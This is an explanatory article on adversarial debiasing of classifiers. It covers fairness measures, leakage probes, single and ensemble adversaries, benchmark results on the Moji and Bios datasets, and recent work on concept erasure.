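# Debiasing with several adversaries, and how it compares with FairBatch and other reweighting methods

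## Protected attributes, fairness measures and training against one adversary

Adversarial debiasing trains a classifier so that its decisions depend less on a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or gender that should not affect them. The classifier trains alongside a second network, the adversary, which learns to predict the protected attribute from the classifier's internal representation of each input. Training adjusts the representation to make the adversary fail. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have applied the method to census records, tweets, biographies and treatment choices.

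One adversary usually misses some of the information it should detect, so later versions use several at once. Another family of methods changes the mix of examples that the model trains on. The most relevant of these here is FairBatch, which keeps adjusting the mix during training. Comparing the two approaches requires an agreed definition of "less biased", and the papers use several definitions that can conflict.

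### Why withholding the attribute fails

Removing the protected attribute from a biased classifier's input is the simplest remedy, but it usually fails because other features correlate with the attribute and the model can use them in its place. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) shows the problem in an artificial example. Each person belongs to group 0 or group 1 and has a hidden score that averages one unit higher in group 1. The outcome depends on the hidden score plus noise. The model gets the group and a second noisy reading of the score, and an ordinary logistic regression puts a weight of about 0.7 on each. Deleting the group leaves the noisy reading, which is higher on average in group 1, so the predictions still differ by group. The model whose predictions were independent of group kept the group as an input but gave it a negative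 weight. It used 0.6 times the reading minus 0.6 times the group, which cancels the difference in averages.

Text contains far more of these substitutes, or proxies. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to predict people's occupations from their online biographies. They then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "mr" and "ms", and trained again. The gaps between men and women shrank but did not close. To see how much information about gender remained, they trained another classifier to predict gender from the stripped biographies. Their sample had equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. The gender classifier reached 65.5% using only which words were present, and 68.2% as a neural network. The most predictive words were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female", and the occupation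 classifier put more weight on "women" after the pronouns were deleted. They concluded that deleting every word that correlates with gender would not be feasible.

### The fairness measures, from one table of counts

Suppose a model screens 100 job applicants from each of two groups, and half of each group is qualified.

| | Qualified, accepted | Qualified, rejected | Unqualified, accepted | Unqualified, rejected |
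|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Group B | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |

Demographic parity requires that each group receive positive decisions at the same rate. The model accepts 50 of the 100 applicants in each group, so it meets this requirement.

Equal opportunity requires the model to accept the same share of people in each group among those whose correct label is positive, here the qualified. This share is called the true positive rate (TPR). The model accepts 40 of 50 qualified people in group A (80%) and 30 of 50 in group B (60%), so it violates equal opportunity, with a TPR gap of 20 percentage points. Equalized odds requires equal acceptance rates for every correct label, so it also covers the unqualified. The model wrongly accepts 20% of them in group A and 40% in group B, which is also a gap of 20 points.

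*Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2022) uses a similar example, taken from a textbook, to explain what demographic parity misses. An employer who selects carefully from one group and arbitrarily from the other, but accepts the same share of each, satisfies demographic parity while hiring more unsuitable people from the second group.

A TPR gap can also make an existing gender imbalance worse. In the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected, women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set. A classifier with access to names and pronouns recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. A recruiter choosing only from the surgeons it correctly identified would have had a pool that was 11.6% female. Across occupations, the TPR tended to be lower for whichever gender was in the minority.

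Most papers combine the gaps for all classes into one number. For each class, Han and colleagues add up the distances between each group's TPR and the overall TPR, and then take the root mean square of these sums over the classes. In the table the overall TPR is 70%, so the two groups contribute 10 points each and the gap is 20. For the class "unqualified", the corresponding rate is the share of unqualified people whom the model rejects. This is 80% for one group and 60% for the other, so the gap is again 20. The combined gap is therefore 20 points, and the fairness score, which is 100 minus the gap, is 80. Squaring gives large gaps extra weight, so gaps of 40 and 0 combine to about 28, whereas a plain average would be 20.

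With two groups, the sum of deviations equals the difference between their rates, because the overall rate lies between the two. With four groups, the sum has four deviations, so the score is on a different scale. Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *fairlib* that the details of the calculation vary widely between papers. Their open-source library computes the measures in the same way for 14 debiasing methods.

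These papers use "equal opportunity" for a score that covers all classes, not only the favourable one. With two classes, this is equivalent to equalized odds. With 28 occupations, it is slightly weaker, because it measures how often the model recognises female surgeons, for example, but not which wrong occupations it assigns to those it misclassifies.

Leakage measures whether the protected attribute can still be recovered from the model, regardless of the model's predictions. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) set out the usual test in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. After training ends, they freeze the encoder, the part of the model that turns an input into a vector of numbers called its representation. They then train a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the attribute from those vectors. The attacker's accuracy is the leakage, and 50% is chance when two groups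 are equally common. Unlike the adversary, the attacker is trained after the encoder is frozen, so the encoder can't adapt to it. In one test, they trained an encoder only to predict the sentiment of tweets, on data where race and sentiment were uncorrelated. An attacker still predicted the race label correctly 64.5% of the time.

Measured leakage depends on which part of the model the attacker is given. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) ran a linear attacker on a standard sentiment model with no debiasing. The attacker recovered the race label with 85.6% accuracy from the last hidden layer and 70.1% from the model's output, so much of the information about race in the hidden layer did not reach the output.

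The invented table records only decisions, so an attacker can use only the output. Of the 100 accepted applicants, 50 come from each group, and the same holds for the rejected. An attacker who sees only the decision is therefore right 50% of the time, which means there is no leakage. An attacker who also knows who was qualified can do better by guessing group A whenever the decision was correct and group B whenever it was wrong. That guess is right for 80 people in group A and 40 in group B, or 60% overall.

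### Training against one adversary

In adversarial debiasing the encoder feeds two networks. The main classifier predicts the main-task label, such as the sentiment of a tweet, and the adversary predicts the protected attribute. Write L(y) for the main classifier's loss and L(g) for the adversary's. Both are cross-entropy losses: the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. All three parts train on one objective:

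**min over encoder and main classifier, max over adversary: L(y) − λL(g)**

The adversary's weights affect only L(g), which has a minus sign, so maximising the expression over those weights reduces L(g) and trains the adversary to predict the protected attribute. The encoder's weights are trained to minimise the same expression, which favours a small L(y) and a large L(g). The adversarial weight λ sets how much the main-task loss can rise in exchange for a given increase in the adversary's loss. The adversary is not needed after training, so the finished model has the same architecture as one trained without it.

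Suppose a training step uses one example, whose correct label is "positive" and whose group is A. The encoder computes a representation, from which the main classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 and the adversary gives "group A" a probability of 0.8. Their losses are 0.36 and 0.22, respectively. With λ at 0.8, the objective is 0.36 − 0.8 × 0.22, or 0.18. If a different representation lowered the adversary's probability to 0.5 and left the main classifier's unchanged, the adversary's loss, L(g), would rise to 0.69 and the objective would fall to −0.20.

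The backward pass computes the gradients that determine how the encoder changes the representation. Suppose that raising one number in the representation slightly would lower both losses, with a gradient of −0.3 for L(y) and −0.5 for L(g). The main classifier and the adversary each update their own weights to lower their own loss. But before the adversary's gradient enters the encoder, the procedure multiplies it by −λ. At λ = 0.8, −0.5 becomes +0.4, and the encoder receives −0.3 + 0.4 = +0.1. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the encoder's update lowers this number, losing some information about the main task in order to hide the group. At λ = 0.5, the sum would be −0.05 and the update would raise the number. If the number carried no information about the group, its gradient for L(g) would be zero, and the update would raise it at any λ.

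This sign flip is called gradient reversal. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced it for domain adaptation, which means making a classifier trained on one kind of data work on another. The method places a layer with no trainable weights between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes its input through unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. Without it, ordinary gradient descent would train the encoder to help the adversary tell the groups apart. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the layer as a "pseudo-function", since no real function satisfies both of its equations, R(x) = x and dR/dx = −I. With this layer, standard training software can train the encoder and the adversary in one pass. Training aims for a saddle point, where neither can improve alone.

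The results are sensitive to λ. In their 2021 experiments on the tweet data that most of these papers use, Han and colleagues found that raising λ from 0.01 to about 1 shrank the gaps between groups and raised accuracy for both. Above roughly 16, the model became more biased again. They chose 0.8 for λ.

### Origins and variants

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, took the idea from domain adaptation and applied it to fairness. They tested it on census records, predicting income with gender as the protected attribute, and on hospital records, predicting readmission with race as the protected attribute. They updated the adversary on one batch of data and the rest of the model on the next, instead of reversing gradients. They also identified a problem that the method still has. An adversary that is too good gives the encoder only weak gradients, and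 one that is too poor gives it gradients with no useful information. It sometimes helped to pause the adversary's updates when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and to pause the encoder's updates when the adversary's accuracy fell below a threshold such as 60%.

They argued for working on the representation because someone else could reuse it. If no classifier of a given type can use the representation to tell the groups apart, no decision rule of that type built on it can treat them very differently. One party can therefore clean the data while another builds the predictor. Zhang and colleagues gave up this advantage by giving their adversary only the model's output, such as its predicted probabilities, so their method protects only that prediction. They also changed the encoder's update, which pushes against the adversary and also removes any component of the main-task gradient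 that would help the adversary. On the census data, their model came within 1% of equalized odds. They proved that the method reaches its fairness target under certain conditions, including a convexity assumption that they acknowledge most neural networks do not meet.

Recent papers still use a single adversary. *FairITR* (Chen, Qian and Chen, 2026) attaches one to the last hidden layer of a network that chooses among several treatments. Because adversarial training can be unstable, it also adds a penalty on the covariance between the network's output and the protected attribute. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) uses gradient reversal, with λ set to 0.5, in a hate-speech classifier built on the language model RoBERTa. The adversary predicts which of eight groups a post is about.

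### What an adversary without the correct label aims at

The standard adversary receives only the representation as input. The encoder fully succeeds against it when the representation is statistically independent of the protected attribute, because even the best possible adversary can then do no better than guess from the group sizes. The main classifier also uses only the representation, so its predictions are independent of the attribute too, which is the definition of demographic parity. This does not guarantee equal opportunity, the measure that most of these papers report, because equal opportunity also depends on the correct label.

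The applicant table shows how much the two can differ. An adversary that reads the model's decisions would score 50%, so training against it would not change the encoder, although the model rejects qualified people in group B twice as often as those in group A. An adversary that also received the correct label could reach 60%, and training would then change the encoder to reduce that score. If the second adversary could learn nothing about group membership, decisions would be independent of group within each class, which is equalized odds. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues gave the label to an adversary that read the model's output when they wanted equalized odds. Adversaries that read the representation mostly did not receive the label until Han and colleagues studied the question in 2022.

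Elazar and Goldberg thought the difference disappeared on balanced data, but the proof in their paper's appendix is wrong. They argue that if no attacker can recover the attribute, and all combinations of label and group are equally common, then the classifier also satisfies equalized odds. They show that the acceptance rates for qualified and unqualified people add up to the same total in each group, but then treat the individual rates as equal. The applicant table is a counterexample. It has 50 people in every combination, and the rates are 80% and 20% in one group and 60% and 40% in the other, so both pairs add up to 100%.

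On unbalanced data, the two aims can conflict. Suppose two groups are equally large, but 80% of the positive training examples come from group A and 80% of the negative ones from group B. A perfect classifier would label 80% of group A and 20% of group B as positive. Its TPR gap would be zero, but it would violate demographic parity by 60 percentage points, and an adversary could guess the group correctly 80% of the time from the prediction alone. Training against that adversary would push the encoder to make the main task worse. The training data in the field's most common benchmark has exactly this 80/20 split.

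The two aims overlap in practice. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, removed attribute information by projection, without an adversary. They observed that hiding the attribute tends to reduce TPR gaps but doesn't guarantee a reduction. They also noted that gender might be unrecoverable across a whole set of biographies but still recoverable among those of nurses, so they trained their attribute classifiers on one occupation at a time.

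### The two main datasets: Moji and Bios

Moji, the benchmark with the 80% skew, is a set of tweets for predicting sentiment, and its "race" label describes dialect. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, began with 59.2 million geotagged tweets sent by 2.8 million US users in 2013. They looked up the racial make-up of the census area each tweet came from, typically a neighbourhood of 600 to 3,000 people, and averaged it for each user. They then used a statistical model to learn which words were associated with which demographics and to estimate how closely each tweet's language matched each group. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood could therefore count as white-aligned if its wording matched that group more closely. The researchers called the neighbourhood figures "a rough proxy" for an author's demographics, and stressed that not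 all African Americans speak African American English (AAE) and not all its speakers are African American.

Elazar and Goldberg turned this collection into a fairness test. They kept tweets that the model assigned to AAE or to Standard American English (SAE) with more than 80% confidence. They labeled sentiment by whether a tweet contained positive or negative emojis, discarded tweets with both, and deleted the emojis from the text. Because the race label comes partly from the words, they described the data as an extreme case, in which the language is very predictive of the attribute. A gain on Moji is better evidence of how a model treats two ways of writing than of how it would treat Black and white authors who write alike.

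The version in later papers has about 200,000 tweets, and its training portion is deliberately biased: 40% AAE and happy, 10% SAE and happy, 10% AAE and sad, and 40% SAE and sad. The test set is balanced, at 25% each. A model that learns to treat AAE as a sign of happiness therefore does well in training but badly on the test set, so a debiasing method can raise both accuracy and fairness on Moji. Ravfogel and colleagues measured how the bias grows with the skew. Even with no skew, when AAE tweets made up half of the happy class, the TPR gap was 19 points. It rose to 29 points at 60%, 38 at 70% and 45 at 80%. Most of these experiments take their input from DeepMoji, a network that other researchers had trained on more than a billion tweets to predict emojis, and keep its weights fixed, so the adversary can influence only the layers on top.

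Bios is a set of biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected from the web, and its imbalances reflect the web's. They searched a large public crawl for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation, and kept the 28 most frequent occupations, which gave 397,340 biographies. The opening sentence supplies the correct label, and the model is given only the rest. Gender is taken from the pronouns, so the data include only two genders. Some pages were no longer available to later users, so Ravfogel and colleagues worked with 393,423 biographies, using 65% for training, 10% for development and 25% for testing.

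The occupations range in size from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers, but the combined TPR gap gives each occupation the same weight. A quarter of the rappers is about 350 people, before any division by gender, so a few dozen predictions in the smallest classes can noticeably change the fairness score.

Two versions of Bios are also in use, and one labels only gender. The other, which Han and colleagues used in 2022, adds economic status ("wealthy" or "rest"), inferred from the country mentioned in the biography's first sentence. This gives four groups, and only 28% of the biographies have both labels. Because the gap formula sums over groups, fairness scores from the two versions are not comparable, even when papers call the dataset by the same name.

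## Why one adversary leaves information behind, and what adding more does

An encoder can retain information about a protected attribute even when its adversary predicts that attribute no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg showed this in 2018, when an attacker trained after the encoder recovered some of the information the adversary had missed. As a partial remedy, they tried using several adversaries at once, and later work on ensembles builds on that experiment.

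### An adversary at chance and an attacker above it

The two main tasks were to predict a tweet's sentiment and to tell, from text with every "@" mention deleted, whether a tweet had mentioned another user. For race, the researchers used 166,000 training tweets and 10,000 development tweets from the dialect-labelled collection. For gender and age, they used 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 development tweets by 436 users, whose details annotators had looked up on LinkedIn. Every combination of main-task label and group was equally common, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

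The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, and it turned each tweet into 300 numbers. The adversary was a small network with one hidden layer. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary, was trained on the same tweets and was evaluated on the same development set, so it differed only in when it was trained.

For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% and fluctuated there. After 50 passes through the training data, it was 49.0%, while the attacker's was 56.0%. Reversing all the adversary's guesses would make it right 51% of the time, so the gap in information is 5 points rather than 7. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy was 59.7%.

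The other pairings of task and attribute gave the same result, with different amounts left behind:

| Main task, attribute | Leakage, no adversary | Leakage, one adversary | Main-task accuracy, no adversary | Main-task accuracy, one adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
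| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

For sentiment and race, adversarial training removed more than half of the leakage above chance. For gender it removed about a sixth.

The problem also occurs outside tweets. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained adversaries on face images, medical records and several other datasets, then attacked the finished models with new networks of the same design as the adversary. On a model that predicts gender from faces, the attacker's accuracy for race fell from 62.2% to 53.3%, but always guessing the most common race would have scored 42.5%. On the medical records, the attacker placed patients in one of nine age bands with 32.5% accuracy before adversarial training and 32.0% after it, compared with 16% for guessing. An earlier study had reported much lower leakage with the same kind of training, but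 Song and Shmatikov pointed out that its attacker was a logistic regression, a weaker classifier than the adversary the encoder trained against.

### Explanations for the gap

Elazar and Goldberg first considered whether overfitting explained the leakage. The encoder and adversary might have removed all the protected information from the training tweets without learning anything that carried over to new ones. They trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. If overfitting were the cause, the attackers should have scored about 50%. The attackers scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, depending on the task and attribute, so the information was still present in the tweets on which the encoder had trained. For sentiment and race, they scored about 62%, higher than on the development set. The ensemble results below all come from the development set and may therefore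 understate the leakage.

A further experiment tested which part of the encoder carried the information. An LSTM encoder has a table of word embeddings, which gives each word its own vector, and a recurrent layer, which combines the vectors into one. The experiment swapped these parts between a leaky encoder, trained with no adversary, and a better-guarded one, trained with five. Leaky embeddings with the guarded recurrent layer gave 59.3% leakage. Guarded embeddings with the leaky recurrent layer gave 67.8%, slightly more than the 64.5% of the fully leaky encoder. The recurrent layer therefore mattered more, although the embeddings contributed too. Both hybrids could still predict sentiment, which suggests that the swapped parts worked together well enough for the comparison to be meaningful.

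Their third hypothesis was that a word appearing only a few times in training gets few updates, so its embedding may keep its association with one group. They repeated the race experiment with ten random seeds, trained an attacker on each encoder, and looked for tweets that at least nine of the ten attackers classified correctly. Many of these contained distinctive words such as "Naw" or "Bestfrand". Words in these tweets were rarer in the training data than words in tweets that split the attackers evenly, and the difference was far too large to be chance. This supports the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because rare words are often more characteristic of a dialect and would turn up in easily classified tweets even if the encoder had treated all words alike. Deleting or replacing the rare words and measuring leakage again would have distinguished between the two explanations.

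In the same analysis, nine or more of the ten attackers were right about 776 of the 10,000 tweets. If each attacker had been right 56% of the time and made errors independently, that number would have been only about 270. Encoders with different random starts thus tended to leak information about the same tweets. Part of this overlap arises because some tweets are easier, but it also suggests that an ensemble of adversaries with the same design may miss the same information.

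The explanations that go beyond these tests are conjecture. The simplest is that the encoder can hide the attribute from the current adversary without removing it. Suppose the representation is a single number, +1 for group A and −1 for group B, and the adversary has learned to predict "A" when the number is positive. The encoder can defeat it by swapping the signs. The adversary then learns the new rule, and the encoder swaps them back. Over many rounds the adversary's accuracy averages 50%, but an attacker trained on any frozen version of the encoder would be right every time.

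An experiment on a different bias suggests that this chase is not the whole explanation. In *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020) ran an independent classifier alongside their adversary while the encoder was still training. It reached 58% accuracy, where always giving the most common answer would score about 34%. The best attacker on the frozen encoder reached 62%. So a classifier could recover most of the information even while the encoder was changing, as long as the encoder was not learning to defeat that classifier. This favours a blind spot in one particular adversary as the explanation. Elazar and Goldberg's results also favour it, since neither resetting the adversary's weights at intervals nor giving it a head start of several epochs improved on their other methods.

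Knobbout (2022), in *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking*, addressed a problem that Edwards and Storkey had noticed, which is that an adversary can be too good or too poor to guide the encoder. A poor adversary's gradients are uninformative and tend to be large, so the encoder takes its biggest steps when it has the least information. Knobbout's remedy is a factor between 0 and 1 that measures how much better the adversary does than guessing. With two groups of equal size, an adversary that is right 60% of the time gets (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, and one that is right 49% of the time gets zero.

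Song and Shmatikov's results fit this account but don't prove it. Raising the adversarial weight in their face-image and restaurant-review models made the attacker more accurate. Song and Shmatikov suggested that the adversary may have dominated the optimisation, making the censoring counterproductive.

### From one adversary to five

Elazar and Goldberg tried three ways to strengthen the adversary: a larger hidden layer, a larger λ, and a plain ensemble, meaning several adversaries of the same design with different random starting weights. Their argument for the ensemble was that a larger λ pushes harder against whatever feature the one adversary has found, whereas several adversaries might each find a different feature. With k adversaries, the encoder and main classifier in effect minimise

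**L(y) − λ[L₁(g) + L₂(g) + … + L_k(g)]**

where L_j(g) is the loss of adversary j. Each adversary minimises its own loss, and gradient reversal supplies the minus sign for the encoder.

The next table gives the results for sentiment and race, first on the balanced data and then on training data with the 80/20 skew between groups. In both cases the attacker was trained and tested on balanced data, so it could not score well merely by detecting sentiment.

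| Adversaries | Leakage, balanced | Sentiment accuracy, balanced | Leakage, skewed | Sentiment accuracy, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 67.4% | 73.5% | 79.5% |
| 1 | 56.0% | 64.7% | 60.6% | 76.8% |
| 2 | 57.4% | 62.4% | 70.8% | 70.6% |
| 3 | 56.5% | 66.5% | 67.9% | 73.6% |
| 5 | 54.8% | 63.8% | 58.6% | 71.5% |

Five adversaries gave the lowest leakage on both versions, but leakage did not fall steadily as adversaries were added. On the skewed data, leakage above chance was 10.6 points with one adversary, 20.8 with two, 17.9 with three and 8.6 with five. With ten adversaries, the main task did not train at all.

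Some of this could be noise from the choice of tweets. An accuracy of 56% on 10,000 tweets has a standard error of √(0.56 × 0.44 / 10,000), or 0.5 percentage points. If the errors of two models are independent, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so differences of up to 1.4 points (two standard errors) could easily arise by chance. The gain from one adversary to five is within that range on the balanced data, at 1.2 points, and somewhat outside it on the skewed data, at 2.0 points.

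That calculation leaves out a larger source of error. Training the same model again with different random weights gives a different encoder, but Elazar and Goldberg repeated runs only for their analysis of consistently classified tweets, so their comparisons of ensembles have no error bars. Their results for different values of λ suggest how much single runs vary. On the skewed data, one adversary with λ at 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 left 15.5, 10.6, 18.2, 12.1 and 12.0 points of leakage above chance. The standard deviation is about 3 points, and λ itself is unlikely to make leakage fall, rise and fall again. A 2-point advantage for five adversaries is small compared with this variation.

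The single adversary with default settings leaked less than any of the nine other single-adversary settings that trained successfully on the skewed data. It may have been a lucky run, so five adversaries may have a larger advantage over one than this comparison shows. The jump to 20.8 points with two adversaries may also be due to an unlucky run. Only repeated runs could show whether either result was due to chance.

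Results for gender and age were also mixed. For gender, leakage above chance fell from 8.5 points with one adversary to 4.1 with five, the lowest of any method tested. For age, it fell from 7.3 to 5.7, but a single adversary with λ lowered to 0.5 gave both lower leakage (4.8 points) and higher main-task accuracy (73.1%, against 70.1% for the ensemble). Elazar and Goldberg concluded that no method was best everywhere and none removed the attribute completely. Combining methods, for example in ensembles of larger adversaries, brought no further improvement.

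### Summing or averaging the losses

Their formula sums the adversaries' losses, so adding adversaries also changes how hard training pushes the encoder. In the earlier gradient-reversal example, with λ at 0.8, the encoder received −0.3 from the main task and +0.4 from the adversary, for a total of +0.1. With five identical adversaries, each contributing +0.4, the encoder would receive −0.3 + 2.0 = +1.7. One adversary with λ at 4 would have the same effect. In general, summing the losses of k identical adversaries has the same effect on the encoder as using one adversary with weight kλ.

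Dividing the sum by k removes this effect. Five identical adversaries then contribute +0.4 in total, and the encoder receives +0.1, as it did with one. Han and colleagues, in their 2021 experiments, and Stacey and colleagues both averaged the losses this way. With five adversaries, λ = 1 under a sum corresponds to λ = 5 under an average, so λ values are not directly comparable between papers that sum the losses and papers that average them.

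Elazar and Goldberg's results show that their adversaries were not identical in practice. With one adversary at λ = 5, sentiment accuracy stayed at 50.0% on both the balanced and the skewed data, which means the model had not learned the main task. With five adversaries at λ = 1, accuracy reached 63.8% on the balanced data and 71.5% on the skewed data. If all five had sent the encoder the same gradient, they would have had the same effect as the single adversary at λ = 5.

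Gradients that point in different directions partly cancel, which would explain the difference. If the k gradients have equal length and every pair has a cosine similarity of c, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, their sum is √(k + k(k − 1)c) times as long as one of them. For five adversaries, this factor is 5 if c is 1, about 3.9 if c is 0.5, and 2.2 if c is 0. For ten, it is 10, 7.4 and 3.2. A single adversary trained successfully at λ = 3 and failed at λ = 5, so a similarity of about 0.5 would fit everything they observed, with five adversaries just below the level at which training fails and ten well above it. They did not measure the gradients, so this is only a consistency check. But they did report that with five adversaries, sentiment accuracy stayed at chance for five epochs before rising, as one would expect close to the limit.

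A higher λ does not seem to fully explain the ensemble's result either. On the balanced data, a single adversary left 57.3% leakage at λ = 2 and 60.2% at λ = 3, against 54.8% for the ensemble of five. If the ensemble had only the effect of raising λ, its leakage should have been close to the single adversary's at those settings. Each figure comes from one run, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

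Averaging instead weakens the push on the encoder when the adversaries' gradients point in different directions. Five averaged gradients at right angles to one another push only 0.45 times as hard as one adversary, so the ensemble may look weak just because of the smaller push. A comparison of one adversary with several is fair only if λ is tuned separately for each number of adversaries.

### Giving each adversary a random part of the representation

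Giving adversaries different starting weights is a weak way to make them differ, since they all receive the same representation and can come to rely on the same features. *Censoring Representations with Multiple-Adversaries over Random Subspaces* (Iwasawa, Nakayama and Matsuo, 2018) instead gives each adversary a random part of the representation. An adversary that doesn't receive the numbers that best predict the attribute has to predict it from the others.

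Suppose one number in the representation reveals the group clearly and another reveals it faintly. An adversary that receives every number will mostly use the clear one, and the encoder learns to remove that. If five adversaries each receive a random half of the numbers, each has about a one in four chance of receiving the faint number without the clear one, and the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. The drawback is that the adversaries can miss information that exists only in combinations. If the group can be inferred only from two numbers together, an adversary that receives just one of them cannot detect it, and the chance that at least one of the five receives both is again about 76%. For a combination of three numbers, the chance falls to 49%.

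Iwasawa and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in which the attribute to hide was the user's identity. They had met this problem in their work on wearable sensors, where a network that recognises activities such as walking can also unintentionally learn to tell wearers apart. Iwasawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2017) had used a single adversary to counter this. The ensemble gave better results than earlier methods on all three tasks without significantly reducing the usefulness of the data. Their preliminary theory, about how well the adversary's gradients generalise, suggested that an adversary's accuracy does not determine how useful it is for training the encoder. If so, an adversary that sees only half the representation can be useful even if it is less accurate. However, hiding a user's identity is a privacy goal, and achieving it does not show that decisions become more equal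 between groups.

Others have tried to force the disagreement directly, by adding a penalty when adversaries use similar features.

### Up to twenty adversaries against a bias in language inference

The most thorough test of the plain ensemble concerns a bias unrelated to demographics. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or neither. In SNLI, the standard training set, crowd workers who wrote contradictions often used words such as "no" and "never". A model can therefore learn the writers' habits instead of the task and reach 67% accuracy from the hypothesis alone, twice the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

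Stacey and colleagues trained adversaries to predict the answer from the representation of the hypothesis, while the encoder learned to defeat them and the main classifier learned to answer from both sentences. They trained 1, 5, 10 or 20 linear adversaries, with representations of four sizes. Then they froze the encoder and trained 20 new attackers from different random starts. They recorded the best attacker's accuracy, which is a stricter test than a single attacker:

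| Adversaries in training | 256 numbers in the representation | 512 numbers | 1,024 numbers | 2,048 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 65% | 66% | 66% |
| One | 44% | 52% | 58% | 62% |
| Five | 42% | 45% | 53% | 58% |
| Ten | 43% | 44% | 52% | 57% |
| Twenty | 44% | 44% | 52% | 53% |

A larger representation gives the encoder more places to leave information, and one adversary misses more of it. With a representation of 256 numbers, using more than one adversary, even 20, made almost no difference. With 2,048 numbers, attackers' accuracy kept falling as adversaries were added, but with 20 it was 53%, still far above guessing.

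They also repeated the comparison of one and five adversaries with ten random seeds, which Elazar and Goldberg had not done. At 512, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, five adversaries lowered the attacker's average accuracy by 4.0, 6.3 and 2.9 points. All three differences were statistically significant after correcting for four comparisons. At 256, the difference was 0.6 points and not significant.

Adding adversaries did not increase their total weight, because their losses were averaged, so extra weight cannot explain the gain. The objective was (1 − λ) times the main loss minus λ times the average adversary loss, so λ = 0.9 gives the adversaries nine times the weight of the main task. Stacey and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.001 to 0.999, and their results are the best evidence that using several adversaries has an effect that raising λ does not. One adversary removed some bias at 0.9 and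 above, but main-task accuracy fell sharply. Twenty adversaries consistently removed more bias, and accuracy had not begun to drop even at the highest values.

It is less certain that the cleaner representation made for a better model. They tested the models on SNLI and 12 other datasets, where the writers' habits should help less. Compared with no debiasing, accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 points with one adversary and 2.5 points with 20. But the net difference between one and 20 comes entirely from three datasets, and on the other ten the gains and losses roughly cancel. On a version of SNLI restricted to examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, accuracy across ten runs of each improved on the baseline by 1.1 points with one adversary (p = 0.07) and 1.6 points with 20 (p = 0.015). The result with 20 passes the usual significance threshold and the result with one narrowly misses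 it, but this doesn't show that 20 adversaries beat one, and they did not report a test of that difference.

The largest qualification comes from their own experiment with a more powerful attacker. The results above use linear attackers, which can only add up the numbers in the representation with fixed weights. They repeated two of the settings with non-linear networks as adversary, attacker or both:

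| Adversaries | Linear attacker, 512 numbers | Non-linear attacker, 512 numbers | Linear attacker, 2,048 numbers | Non-linear attacker, 2,048 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 44% | 66% | 56% | 66% |
| Non-linear | 55% | 60% | 61% | 62% |

The smaller representation had five adversaries and the larger one ten. Linear adversaries hid the bias from linear classifiers but not from non-linear ones, which recovered as much of it as linear classifiers had recovered without debiasing. Non-linear adversaries protected better against non-linear classifiers but worse against linear ones. Stacey and colleagues suggested that non-linear adversaries may need larger ensembles, but they did not test any.

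Protection from linear attackers may be enough for a model whose last step is linear, because that step cannot use information that a linear classifier cannot find. It is not enough if someone else reuses the representation in a deeper network.

### Stronger attackers in recent work

Researchers now study this problem as concept erasure, which means removing one kind of information from a representation. Several methods can guarantee that no linear classifier will recover the attribute, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that this does not make the representation independent of the attribute, so a non-linear attacker may still recover it. Non-linear adversaries provide no guarantee. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) lists gradient reversal among the methods that do not fully remove the attribute, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) says that non-linear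 adversaries often erase incompletely and are sometimes unstable to train. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) reached the same conclusion about existing methods. They proposed a method that removes the attribute gradually after training, so that they could measure how much useful information is lost at each step.

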